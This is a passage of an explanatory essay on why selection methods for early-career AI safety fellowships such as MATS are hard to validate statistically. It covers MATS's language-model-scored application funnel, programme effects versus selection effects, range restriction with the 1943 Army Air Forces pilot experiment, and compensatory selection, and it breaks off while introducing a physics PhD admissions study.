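# Statistical obstacles to validating selection methods for early-career AI safety researchers

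## How safety programmes choose people, and what it would mean to check the choice

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through systems that act against their operators' intentions. Many people enter the field through fellowships, which are programmes of a few months, usually paid, in which a newcomer works on a research project under an experienced researcher. Far more people apply than the programmes can take, and most applicants have published little, so staff and mentors have to judge from test scores, past projects, references and interviews who is likely to become a good researcher. Validating a selection method means checking those judgements against what people went on to do. Psychologists who study hiring have worked on this problem for about a century. The fellowships have mostly not attempted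 it, partly because the records a selection process leaves behind are poor statistical evidence of whether it worked.

### The MATS summer 2026 cohort

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs one of the largest of these fellowships, mostly in Berkeley, with some fellows in London. It pairs fellows with mentors from groups such as Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research for 10 to 12 weeks. On its programme page, MATS described the summer 2026 cohort, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, as its largest to date, and it did not require experience in AI safety. In its call for the next cohort, MATS said it looks for talent "that traditional pipelines might overlook", so its selection depends more on whatever scores and tests it uses in place of a conventional record.

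The fullest account of how MATS filled those places is an unsigned analysis of its selection data, MATS (2026), dated 10 May 2026. In earlier cohorts, each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a common research agenda) had largely reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS moved the early stages to a central review and used language models for much of the work.

Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation and picked one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum bar, and language models then scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track, which about three quarters of applicants chose, MATS combined the scores into one number between 0 and 4:

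composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams in question. For example, an applicant might score 3 for research in an adjacent area, 3, 2 and 4 for the three technical parts, and 3 for soft skills. The multiplier reduces the research score to 2.55, technical execution comes to 2.9, and the composite is 2.74. The composite would be about 2.97 if the model had classed the same research as directly relevant and about 2.37 if it had classed it as distant, a difference of 0.6 points.

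Those who got through chose particular streams, whose mentors read the applications, in many cases set a work test or held an interview, and ranked the people they wanted. The numbers at each step come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
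| Taken further by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The text accompanying this table gives the number sent on to mentor review as about 600, not 804. Part of the difference is probably due to applicants who entered the mentor-review pool outside the usual process. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, some joined because the language model had recommended them to particular streams, and others came in by special routes. The text and tables are inconsistent elsewhere too. For example, one summary gives the share of people in mentor review who were ranked as about 30%, but 189 out of 804 is 23.5%.

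MATS has become much harder to get into. In summer 2022, its first round with open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The rate rose slightly to 5.7% in 2026 because the programme grew along with the applicant pool. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort and, before duplicates were removed, 2,210 for the tenth. Other programmes are as selective. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3.5% of applicants. Because the rate is so low, *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* offers applicants a small model for deciding whether applying is worth the time.

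A low acceptance rate does not show that a programme is rejecting the right people. In a public exchange in late 2025, a representative of MATS cited rising mentor ratings, placements and coding-test scores as signs that fellows were getting better. A critic argued that the median fellow had become worse, partly because a prestigious programme attracts people who are good at looking like what it wants. The selection data do not clearly support either view. MATS found that average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the sixth to ninth cohorts, which could mean that quality was steady or that mentors rate fellows relative to the rest of their cohort.

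### The terms

A *predictor* is any information known at application time that a programme uses to choose applicants, such as the composite score. An *outcome measure* is a stand-in for later success, such as a mentor's rating at the end of the fellowship or a job in the field two years on. The *selection ratio* is the share of applicants admitted. With 126 offers for 2,203 applicants, the selection ratio is 5.7%.

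*Correlation* expresses how closely two quantities move together. The usual coefficient, r, is the covariance of the two (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is no straight-line relation and 1 means all the points lie on a rising line. Spearman's version applies the same formula to rank orders instead of raw values. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.25 between an applicant's composite score and the number of streams that ranked them, among 791 empirical-track applicants in mentor review. (The funnel analysis has only 638 such people, apparently under a different definition.) Squaring the coefficient gives the share of variation that the two orderings have in common, here about 6%. High scorers did attract more streams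 on average, but the score is a weak predictor for any one person.

For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts often report the *AUC*, or "area under the curve". Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The composite score's AUC is 0.678 among applicants in mentor review and 0.823 across all 1,683 empirical applicants. The higher figure overstates how well the score predicts mentors' choices, because MATS had used the same score to decide who reached a mentor, and mentors could not rank people they never saw. MATS treats the lower figure as the fairer test.

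Both are estimates from one year's applicants, and another year's would give somewhat different values. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval for the 0.678 estimate runs from 0.631 to 0.724. MATS computed its intervals by bootstrapping. It drew applicants from the data at random, with replacement, until the new set was as large as the original, then recalculated the statistic. It repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

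*Predictive validity* is how well a predictor forecasts the outcome measure, usually given as a correlation. If interview marks from January correlate at 0.3 with mentors' ratings in August, the interview has a predictive validity of 0.3 for those ratings. Its validity may be different for publications or another measure of success.

The AUC of 0.678 measures how well a place on a mentor's list can be predicted. That place is another step in the selection, so by this definition the AUC is not yet evidence about research. It shows that the language models' scores and the mentors' preferences partly agree, which could be because both reflect talent or because both reflect the same impressive-looking CV. When the analysis was written, no mentor had evaluated a fellow from the 2026 cohort, so nobody could tell whether the composite predicts good work even among the people admitted.

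### Two questions that a placement rate leaves open

Programmes more often publish figures about their alumni. In a 2024 MATS survey, 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded, 46% of the total. Of these, 78% described their work as alignment research, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. Anthropic reports that over 65% of participants in its fellows programme have published work from it. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships but left open what share were still working in AI safety one, two or three years later.

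It is tempting to read a high placement or publication rate as proof that a programme chooses well, or that it teaches well. These are separate claims. One concerns predictive validity: did the people admitted have better prospects than the people turned away? The other concerns the *programme effect*: did the fellowship change what its participants went on to do? Write A for the share of admitted people who end up in the field, R for the share of rejected people who do, and A₀ for the share of the admitted who would have got there if the programme had turned them down. Then

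A − R = (A − A₀) + (A₀ − R)

The first bracket is the programme effect and the second is the advantage from selection. Suppose that A is 80% and R is 30%. If A₀ is 75%, the selectors picked very well and the fellowship added 5 percentage points. If A₀ is 30%, the selectors did no better than chance and the fellowship added 50. Both cases produce the same published placement rate of 80%. They also produce the same 50-point gap between admitted and rejected applicants, which most programmes do not publish. Nobody can observe A₀ directly, because no one is both admitted and rejected in the same round.

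The usual substitute is to ask alumni what they would otherwise have done, but MATS cautions that such answers in its 2025 survey are respondents' subjective views, not controlled estimates. A₀ may also be high at selective programmes. In MATS's alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined may well have found another way in.

Choosing the applicants most likely to succeed can conflict with choosing those the programme would help most. If a programme wants a good placement rate, an applicant whose chance of a research career would rise from 90% to 95% is a safer choice than one whose chance would rise from 20% to 50%. But the second applicant would gain six times as much, 30 percentage points rather than 5. A programme that has validated its scores against later success has learned to find applicants like the first, and would need evidence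 of how much it changes applicants' chances to find those like the second.

Even if a fellowship changes one person's career, it does not necessarily add a researcher to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the fellowship has changed who holds the job. Evidence on whether the employer would have done so has to come from employers, and programmes rarely ask them.

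### What the programmes have published

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters audited what 17 safety programmes say publicly about their results. They included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, the Anthropic fellowship and the Horizon Fellowship. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. Thomas-Walters used AI to find and extract the claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

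| What the programme had published or done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

The zero in the first row matters most, because neither A₀ nor R can be calculated without some information on people who were turned away. A single overlooked document would make that count wrong, but programme staff replied to the audit in public and none of them pointed to a comparison it had missed. AI Safety Camp came closest to an exception, having commissioned an outside assessment in which assessors traced the careers of 101 participants before and after the camp and judged case by case who would have succeeded without it.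 This is more searching than a survey, but it still relies on the assessors' judgement and has no comparison group of similar people who did not attend.

These programmes already collect data that could be used for the missing comparisons. They score applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters proposed using those records to compare people just above the admission line with people just below it. Some of those who replied also wanted a randomized trial, but that idea was more contentious.

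Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, answered that more evaluation goes on than the public record shows. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly named Open Philanthropy, had carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but never released them, and Kidd expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Kidd thought the funder's staff might well judge impact better than an outside evaluator, because the value of safety research depends on technical and strategic questions that outsiders find hard to assess. On the programme effect, Kidd argued that fellows who could have gone straight into a full-time job at a leading safety organisation would presumably have done so, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige.

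The unpublished reports may justify a grant, but they cannot help another programme decide which of its tests to keep, and Kidd did not say whether they compare fellows with rejected applicants. The argument about jobs is reasonable for the moment of admission, but it does not address where the same people would have been a year or two later. Kidd says the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into the field sooner, so an evaluation should measure how much later they would have entered it without the programme.

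None of the 17 programmes appears to have published a comparison group since the audit. The MATS selection analysis covers five cohorts in detail, but it follows rejected applicants only until their rejection or a later application to MATS. The audit did prompt ML4Good, an AI safety training provider that was not among the 17, to release an impact assessment it had used in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome, and outcome measures chosen before the alumni survey went out. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will aim to add one for its next cohort.

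## Range restriction: why scores look weaker among those admitted

Suppose a fellowship compares the application scores of the 120 people it admitted with the final ratings their mentors gave them, and finds a correlation of 0.22. The same scores could correlate at 0.50 with the ratings that all the applicants would have earned if everyone had taken part. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the score is close to worthless, though staff might reasonably read it that way. A correlation falls when the data cover only people within a narrow band of scores, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

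Scores look weaker among those admitted because admission removes much of the variation in scores but not in the other things that affect later work. In the full pool, scores run from very poor to excellent, and those differences account for a fair part of the differences in later work. Everyone admitted scored well, so the gaps between their scores are small. Their projects, fit with their mentors, health and luck still vary as much as they would in any other group.

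### The formula and its correction

In the simplest case, a programme admits everyone above some score and nobody below it. Write r for the correlation in the applicant pool and r′ for the correlation among those admitted. Write u for the predictor's standard deviation among those admitted divided by its standard deviation in the pool, so that u = 0.5 means that admission halved the spread of scores. Then

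r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula comes from splitting the variance of the outcome (the square of its standard deviation) into two parts. If the total variance in the pool is 1, the predictor accounts for r², and the remaining 1 − r² is scatter around the straight line that relates outcome to score. Admission by score multiplies the predictor's part by u² and leaves the scatter unchanged. The predictor's share of the variance among those admitted is therefore r²u² / (1 − r² + r²u²), and r′ is the square root of that share.

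If a programme admits the top 8% and scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, u is about 0.40. With a true correlation of 0.50, the score accounts for 0.25 of the variance in the pool and scatter for 0.75. Among those admitted, the score's part shrinks to about 0.04 while the scatter stays at 0.75. The score then accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variance, so the correlation falls to about 0.22, the square root of 5%.

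Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, tabulated u for a range of selection ratios. Putting their values into the formula gives the correlations that a programme would see:

| Share admitted | u | A true 0.50 appears as | A true 0.30 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
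| 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Much of the drop in correlation occurs even when a programme is only moderately selective. Admitting half of applicants lowers a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.33, whereas cutting the admission rate from 10% to 1% lowers it by only another 0.05.

The calculation also runs backwards. Swap the two correlations and replace u with U = 1/u:

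r = r′U / √(1 − r′² + r′²U²)

With r′ = 0.22 and U = 2.5, this gives 0.49, which differs from the original 0.50 only because of rounding. Karl Pearson published the mathematics in 1903, and psychologists still use it to estimate what a test's correlation would have been in the whole pool.

The correction assumes that the relationship between score and outcome is linear across the entire applicant pool, including the range where nobody was admitted and there are no outcomes to check. A programme that admits 5% of applicants is therefore using a line fitted to a small group at one end to describe the other 95%. The corrected value will be too low if the relationship flattens among very strong applicants, and too high if the score matters only near the top. The formula also assumes that outcomes vary equally widely at every score and that the programme selected people on this score alone, and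 it requires knowing the spread of scores in the pool.

### The Army Air Forces experiment

The obvious way to test whether range restriction makes scores look weaker is to admit every applicant and compare their scores with their later performance. The US Army Air Forces did something close to this in 1943.

From January 1942, the US Army Air Forces used aptitude tests to choose aircrew. Applicants first sat a written Qualifying Examination, which at different times rejected between a quarter and a half of them. Those who passed took a longer set of written and apparatus tests. Psychologists combined the results into a "stanine", a score from 1 to 9 for each kind of aircrew job. By the end of the war, a candidate for pilot training needed a pilot stanine of at least 7. The programme therefore had data on flying performance only for high scorers, because it turned the other applicants away.

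Robert Thorndike, a Columbia University psychologist then serving as a major, described the experiment in a chapter of DuBois's *The Classification Program* (1947). One reason he gave for it was that results from real trainees would persuade laymen more than a calculation would. Another was that statisticians ought to check the assumptions behind their corrections, and a third was that some of the mathematics was unfinished, particularly for candidates who had passed through more than one round of selection.

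Between August and October 1943, selected examining boards offered applicants the chance to skip a preliminary college course and start flying sooner. Men who volunteered and passed the physical examination went into pilot training however badly they did on the tests, and only a criminal record could rule them out. They took the same tests as everyone else and trained alongside ordinary cadets, but the programme left the stanines off their service records so that instructors could not tell who had scored badly. An instructor who knew the scores might have failed the low scorers more readily, which would have made the tests look better than they were.

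The boards recruited 1,311 men, of whom 159 never reached pilot training, some for medical reasons and some because of administrative mix-ups. About 20% of the 1,311 qualified as pilots. The Army Air Forces' *Stanines*, an illustrated summary of the programme, puts the group at about 1,000, the figure usually repeated.

The scores strongly predicted who would succeed in training. According to DuBois's volume, none of the 150 men with a pilot stanine of 1 graduated, and only 16 of the 291 with a 2 or 3 did. Of the 98 men with an 8 or 9, only 15 dropped out because of poor flying, fear or their own request. (The stanines for this top group included a bonus for earlier flying experience.) The Qualifying Examination also predicted graduation, but less strongly. Of the 751 men who passed it, 211 graduated (28%), compared with 45 of the 520 who failed (9%).

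Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, then calculated each test's correlation with success in training twice, once for 1,036 men in the group and once for the 136 of them who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. The second calculation shows what the programme would have found if it had applied those standards. Because the outcome was pass or fail, he used biserial correlations, which estimate each test's correlation with a continuous scale of flying ability, assuming that pass and fail divide that scale in two.

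| Predictor | All 1,036 men | The 136 who would have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Anyone who had only the right-hand column would have dropped the mechanical and coordination tests, although both were useful for choosing among applicants. The stanine, a very good predictor by the standards of this field, would have looked weak.

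The drop from 0.64 to 0.18 is larger than we would expect from range restriction alone. If the top 13% of a normally distributed group had qualified on the stanine alone, the formula would predict a correlation of about 0.34. But the men also had to pass the Qualifying Examination, and the standard formulas do not strictly fit pass-or-fail outcomes. With only 136 men, chance could account for much of the remaining gap, and Thorndike warned readers not to make much of the exact values. The experiment is strong evidence that restriction can make a good test look weak, but weaker evidence that the formula recovers the correct correlation.

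Ordinary cadets had all passed the selection, so the programme had to correct their results for range restriction. Across 20 classes in primary pilot training, with about 137,000 men, the median correlation between stanine and success was 0.41 before correction and 0.52 after it. For about 10,000 trainee navigators, the correction raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.61.

Thorndike was uneasy about these corrected figures. The psychologists had often assumed that scores in the pool varied more than their monthly measurements showed, and overstating that variation makes the correction too large. He also suspected that what counted as failure had changed as the cadets improved. Administrators still pressed schools to fail their usual proportion, so instructors had to find reasons other than bad flying. But the correction assumes that success means the same thing in the selected group as it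 would have in the whole pool.

### Selection on something other than the score

The simple formula applied only when the programme was studying the score it had used to admit people. More often, it had chosen the men on a composite of many tests and wanted to evaluate just one test. This causes *indirect* restriction, in which selecting on one variable, z, narrows the spread of another, x, to the extent that the two are correlated. A fellowship faces the same problem if it picks people by interview and later wants to know whether their coding-test scores predicted anything.

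When Thorndike excluded from the Air Forces data the men who had failed the Qualifying Examination, most of the other tests correlated less strongly with success. He reports in DuBois's volume that the drop was generally largest for the tests most closely correlated with the examination.

Indirect selection usually reduces the spread of a score much less than direct selection does. In Sackett and colleagues' tables, admitting the top 10% on the score x itself leaves 41% of its spread. Admitting the top 10% on another variable, z, leaves 89% if z correlates with x at 0.5, and 76% if the correlation is 0.7. Random error in x preserves more of the spread, because selecting on z does not reduce the spread of the error.

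The correlation can fall much further than the reduced spread of x would suggest if z is also a good predictor of the outcome. Suppose that x, z and the outcome all have normal distributions. The coding test (x) correlates at 0.40 with later research and at 0.50 with the interview (z), and the interview correlates at 0.50 with later research. If only the top 8% by interview are admitted, the coding test keeps 89% of its spread, but its correlation with research falls from 0.40 to 0.24. Part of the original 0.40 came from qualities that both the test and the interview measure, and the admitted people are much alike in those qualities. In more extreme cases, the correlation can vanish or turn negative.

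Pearson's work covers this case as well. Let the dashes again mark correlations among those admitted, and let k = 1/u² − 1, where u is now the ratio of spreads for z. Then

r(x,y) = [r′(x,y) + k·r′(x,z)·r′(y,z)] / √{[1 + k·r′(x,z)²] · [1 + k·r′(y,z)²]}

With the figures in the example, this gives 0.40. But it requires a recorded value of z for everyone, and a selection committee that decided by discussion has no such values.

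### The dispute over how much to correct

For decades, psychologists who study hiring typically pooled many studies of a selection method in a meta-analysis, estimated how far range restriction had reduced the average correlation, and raised it to compensate. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of this work became the standard reference. It reported validities for predicting job performance of 0.51 for cognitive ability tests and 0.54 for work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job.

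Sackett and colleagues argued that many of these corrections were far too large. They accepted the formula but objected to the values of u that researchers had put into it.

Some studies are *predictive*: the employer tests applicants, hires some and measures their performance later. Others are *concurrent*: researchers test people who already work there and compare the results with current performance. In a concurrent study, the employer nearly always chose those workers by some other method, so any restriction is indirect and, on this argument, usually slight. But only predictive studies normally record the spread among applicants, so meta-analysts took u from those and applied it to everything. In one European review of ability tests, 78% of the studies were concurrent. The reviewers estimated U from 20 of their 120 studies, partly by guessing it from hiring rates, and raised an observed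 correlation of 0.29 to 0.62. (Part of that rise allowed for unreliable performance ratings, which is a separate correction.)

The well-known validity estimate of 0.51 for ability tests came from a set of US employment service studies in which test scores had played no part in hiring. Hunter put the spread of scores among workers at 0.67 of the spread among applicants. Indirect selection could have produced a ratio that low only if nearly every employer had hired very selectively on another measure that correlated at 0.90 or more with the test. A later batch of 264 similar studies gave a ratio of 0.94. One meta-analysis of interviews assumed that employers in concurrent studies had hired 5% of their applicants, although the figure was nearer 50% in the predictive studies, where data were available.

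After removing the corrections they thought unfounded and adding newer studies, Sackett and colleagues arrived at these estimates:

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | Newer data, and no correction based on an assumed hiring rate |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | Newer data, and no correction based on an assumed hiring rate |
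| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | Newer data |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | Newer data |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | Smaller correction for restriction |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | Smaller correction for restriction |
| Work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | Counts experience before hiring, not time in the current job |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers follow a set scoring scheme, had the highest average validity, at 0.42. But their validity varies a lot between employers. The estimates imply that it would be below 0.18 in about one setting in ten, so no single programme can count on the average. Work samples are the method closest to the work tests that some fellowship mentors set. Their estimated validity fell mainly because a proper meta-analysis replaced an early study, and range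 restriction had little to do with it.

When Sackett and colleagues lacked the data for a sound correction, they preferred to make no correction and accept a small underestimate. To test how much this mattered, they assumed strong indirect selection and less reliable performance ratings. This raised the estimate for ability tests from 0.31 to 0.36, still well below 0.51.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which discussed the practical consequences, drew criticism. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) objected to what they saw as a blanket rule against correcting concurrent studies. They noted that restriction differs by predictor, with u averaging around 0.70 for ability tests and 0.90 for personality measures. They also cited a separate paper by Oh, Le and Roth that offers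 evidence against the claim that indirect selection normally leaves at least 90% of the spread. They added that restriction may have occurred even when the applicants' spread is unknown. In such cases, they preferred to use the spread in national data on job applicants, reduced somewhat because applicants for any one job are more alike. An earlier study by Sackett himself had put that reduction at about 10% for an ability test.

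Oh and colleagues also argued that nobody has shown predictive and concurrent studies to differ much in range restriction, citing older reviews in which the two designs gave similar raw correlations. This is weak evidence, because raw correlations also depend on other things that differ between the designs, such as how hard people try on a test when no job is at stake and how much they have already learned at work. The two designs could therefore give similar raw correlations even if the amount of restriction differed.

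The critics have a stronger case against a fixed rule. The tables behind the 2022 paper show that selection on z has little effect on the spread of x when x and z correlate at 0.5 or less, but they cannot show how closely the two correlated in hundreds of old studies that never recorded how the employer had hired. If the employer's earlier method was good, the correlation between x and performance may also fall by more than the loss of spread suggests, as in the coding-test example.

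As of late 2026, the dispute does not appear settled. Some later work starts from the lower figures. For example, *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, uses them to reconsider how much weight employers should give to ability tests. The case against borrowing u from unrelated studies, or making it up, looks sound. It is harder to say how much restriction there was in the old ability-test data, and it may be impossible to find out.

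### Correcting a programme's own numbers

A fellowship is in a better position than the people arguing over those old studies because it has scores for both rejected and admitted applicants, so it can calculate u directly. It should do this separately for each predictor, since selection may have narrowed the spread of coding test scores and reference ratings by very different amounts.

A program should not calculate u from its acceptance rate. Sackett and colleagues describe a check on 174 American colleges, using each college's own SAT data. On average, the spread of scores among applicants was 1.2 times the spread among enrolled students. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants. If they had based those offers only on the SAT, the ratio would have been 1.54. Admissions officers also used other information, so some of their selectivity was unrelated to the test.

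The same error would be easy to make with the MATS data. Offers went to 5.7% of applicants, but the composite mainly determined which 36.5% reached mentor review, and the mentors' choices after that followed it only loosely. Selecting 5.7% on the composite alone would reduce its spread to about 0.38 of the original, so u would be 0.38. A rough calculation for the actual process, assuming normally distributed scores, puts u a little above 0.5. If the composite correlated at 0.15 with the fellows' later ratings, correcting for range restriction would raise that to 0.37 with a u of 0.38 and to 0.28 with a u of 0.53. MATS could calculate u from its own records rather than rely on either estimate.

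Selection in several stages makes correction harder, because only applicants who reach the interview have interview marks. A programme can correct the interview's validity to the group it interviewed, but not to everyone who applied, since it doesn't know how widely marks would have varied across the whole pool. Oh and colleagues note that the traditional formulas do not directly fit selection by successive hurdles, which more and more employers use. Corrections exist for some of these cases, but they need the scores from every stage. Programmes that keep only the final decision, or a total score without its components, cannot apply them.

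A correction also magnifies sampling error. With 120 fellows, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.38. After correction with u = 0.40, the estimate is about 0.50 and the interval is 0.10 to 0.72, even if every assumption holds. A programme that publishes the corrected figure should also give the raw one beside it, the value of u and the source of that value.

Which of the two figures is relevant depends on the decision. To decide whether to keep using a test to screen thousands of applicants, staff need the correlation in the whole pool. If they want to use the test to rank a shortlist of people who all did well on it, the lower correlation is closer to what they need, and correcting it for range restriction would make them overconfident.

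The correction cannot fix an outcome measure whose standard changes with the intake, as Thorndike worried it did in the flying schools. If mentors rate fellows against the rest of their cohort, a 7 in a highly selective year may describe better work than an 8 in an earlier, less selective one. The correction adjusts for the spread of application scores, so it cannot put those ratings on a common scale.

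## Why a useful test can show no correlation among those admitted

Most fellowships admit people on an overall judgement in which strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which is called *compensatory selection*. An applicant with a poor coding score needs other strengths to get in, such as a good paper or a warm reference, while one with a brilliant score can get in with less. Among those admitted, high coding scores therefore tend to go with weaker evidence elsewhere, even if the two were unrelated in the applicant pool. This means a test that predicts good research among applicants can show no correlation with it, or even a negative one, among those admitted.

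*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) gives an example from basketball. Height helps a player, but among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, it did not correlate significantly with points scored or with a measure of each player's contribution to wins. The same was true among guards, forwards and centres taken separately. The players' heights varied widely, from 5 ft 9 in to 7 ft 3 in, but a short player reaches the NBA only by being exceptional at nearly everything else, which can hide the advantage of height among those selected.

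Statisticians call the underlying effect *Berkson's paradox*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in the 1940s. Allen Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* gives the example of height and jumping ability, which are unrelated in the general population but related among top athletes, because people who are short and cannot jump rarely get that far. Admission is a *collider*, a variable that two others both influence, because the test score and the rest of the application both affect it. Studying only admitted people means conditioning on that collider, which creates an association between the things that led to admission.

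### A worked example

Let X be a test score and Z all the other evidence in an application, reduced to one number. In the pool, the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Later performance is

Y = 0.3X + 0.5Z + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.66, which brings the variance of Y to 1 (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.66). In the pool, X therefore correlates with performance at 0.30 and Z at 0.50. The programme adds X and Z and admits the top 8%.

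The calculation is easiest with the sum, S = X + Z, and the difference, D = X − Z. In the pool, each has a variance of 2 and they are independent of each other. Admission depends only on S. Keeping the top 8% of a normal distribution leaves 15.8% of its variance, so the variance of S falls to 0.316 while that of D stays at 2. Since X = (S + D)/2 and Z = (S − D)/2, the figures among those admitted are:

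- variance of X, and also of Z: (0.316 + 2)/4 = 0.579
- covariance of X and Z: (0.316 − 2)/4 = −0.421
- correlation of X and Z: −0.421/0.579 = −0.73
- covariance of X and Y: 0.3 × 0.579 + 0.5 × (−0.421) = 0.174 − 0.211 = −0.037
- variance of Y: (0.09 + 0.25) × 0.579 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (−0.421) + 0.66 = 0.73
- correlation of X and Y: −0.037/√(0.579 × 0.73) = −0.06

The test still contributes to performance, which accounts for the 0.174. But high scorers tend to have a lower Z, which accounts for the −0.211 and slightly outweighs the test's contribution. The correlation of Z with performance also falls, from 0.50 to 0.25.

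The table repeats the calculation for other admission rates. The last column replaces X with a test that is unrelated to performance but still counts for half of the total.

| Share admitted | Correlation of X and Z | Correlation of X and performance | The same for a worthless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.11 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.47 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
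| 8% | −0.73 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

Range restriction alone could not produce these results. The spread of X among those admitted is 76% of the original, which by the simple formula would reduce the correlation only to 0.23. Selecting on X alone does not change the line relating performance to X, so the correlation keeps its sign, but selecting on the total changes the line's slope because the people admitted with low X are not typical of low scorers. Applying the simple correction would make the estimate slightly worse, changing it from −0.06 to −0.07.

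If the programme admitted people strictly on a total, S, that it recorded for everyone, Pearson's formula for indirect selection recovers the original correlation of 0.30, with S as the selection variable. Huber and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about this case when they write that they know of no technique that corrects for compensatory selection. A regression of performance on X and Z together would also recover the coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5, because admission adds no information once both scores are in the equation. But Z has to include everything the selectors took into account. The estimate is also imprecise, since the standard error on the 0.3 would be about 0.20 with 60 fellows.

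### Too much weight, or no value?

The programme in the example gives X and Z equal weight, although the correct ratio is 3 to 5. At this ratio, X would have correlated with performance at +0.06 among those admitted. In this model, when the weights are correct, every useful predictor has a positive correlation with performance among those admitted, however small. A negative correlation means that the selectors gave the predictor too much weight, though they may still have been right to give it some.

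Alexander Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, found the same pattern in simulations of physics graduate admissions. Each simulated student had a test score and a level of research experience, which were independent of each other and equally important to performance. Performance depended on the product of the two, so a student very weak in one gained little from being strong in the other. 23% of the students got in. When the committee counted the test twice as heavily as experience, the test had no significant correlation with performance among those admitted. In the less competitive half of programmes, the correlation was clearly negative, because the committee had let in high scorers with hardly any research experience, who did badly.

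Small also tried admitting everyone and then looking only at the most successful 5%, 2% or 1%. This still weakened the correlations and produced spurious negative correlations between the students' strengths. A fellowship would face the same problem if it looked at the applications of its star alumni to see what they had in common.

Huber and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of a negative correlation among those admitted is evidence that a test works, because a worthless test that selectors relied on should produce one. In their simulations, this was true even when the programme rejected only 5% of applicants. This reasoning holds only if selectors gave the test weight, the rest of the application predicts success, and the sample is large enough to distinguish zero from a modest negative correlation. In the table above, a worthless test has a correlation of only −0.05 when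 5% of applicants are rejected, and no fellowship has enough people to detect that.

### The dispute over physics PhD admissions

Physicists have argued over this problem using data on PhD students. Many American graduate schools have asked applicants for scores on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which include general quantitative and verbal tests and a physics test. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues collected records on 3,962 students who had started physics PhDs in 24 programmes, about 13% of the national intake from 2000 to 2010, for *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (2019). They modelled the chance of finishing as a function of undergraduate grades, the three GRE scores, demographic details and the programme's rank, grouped into three tiers.

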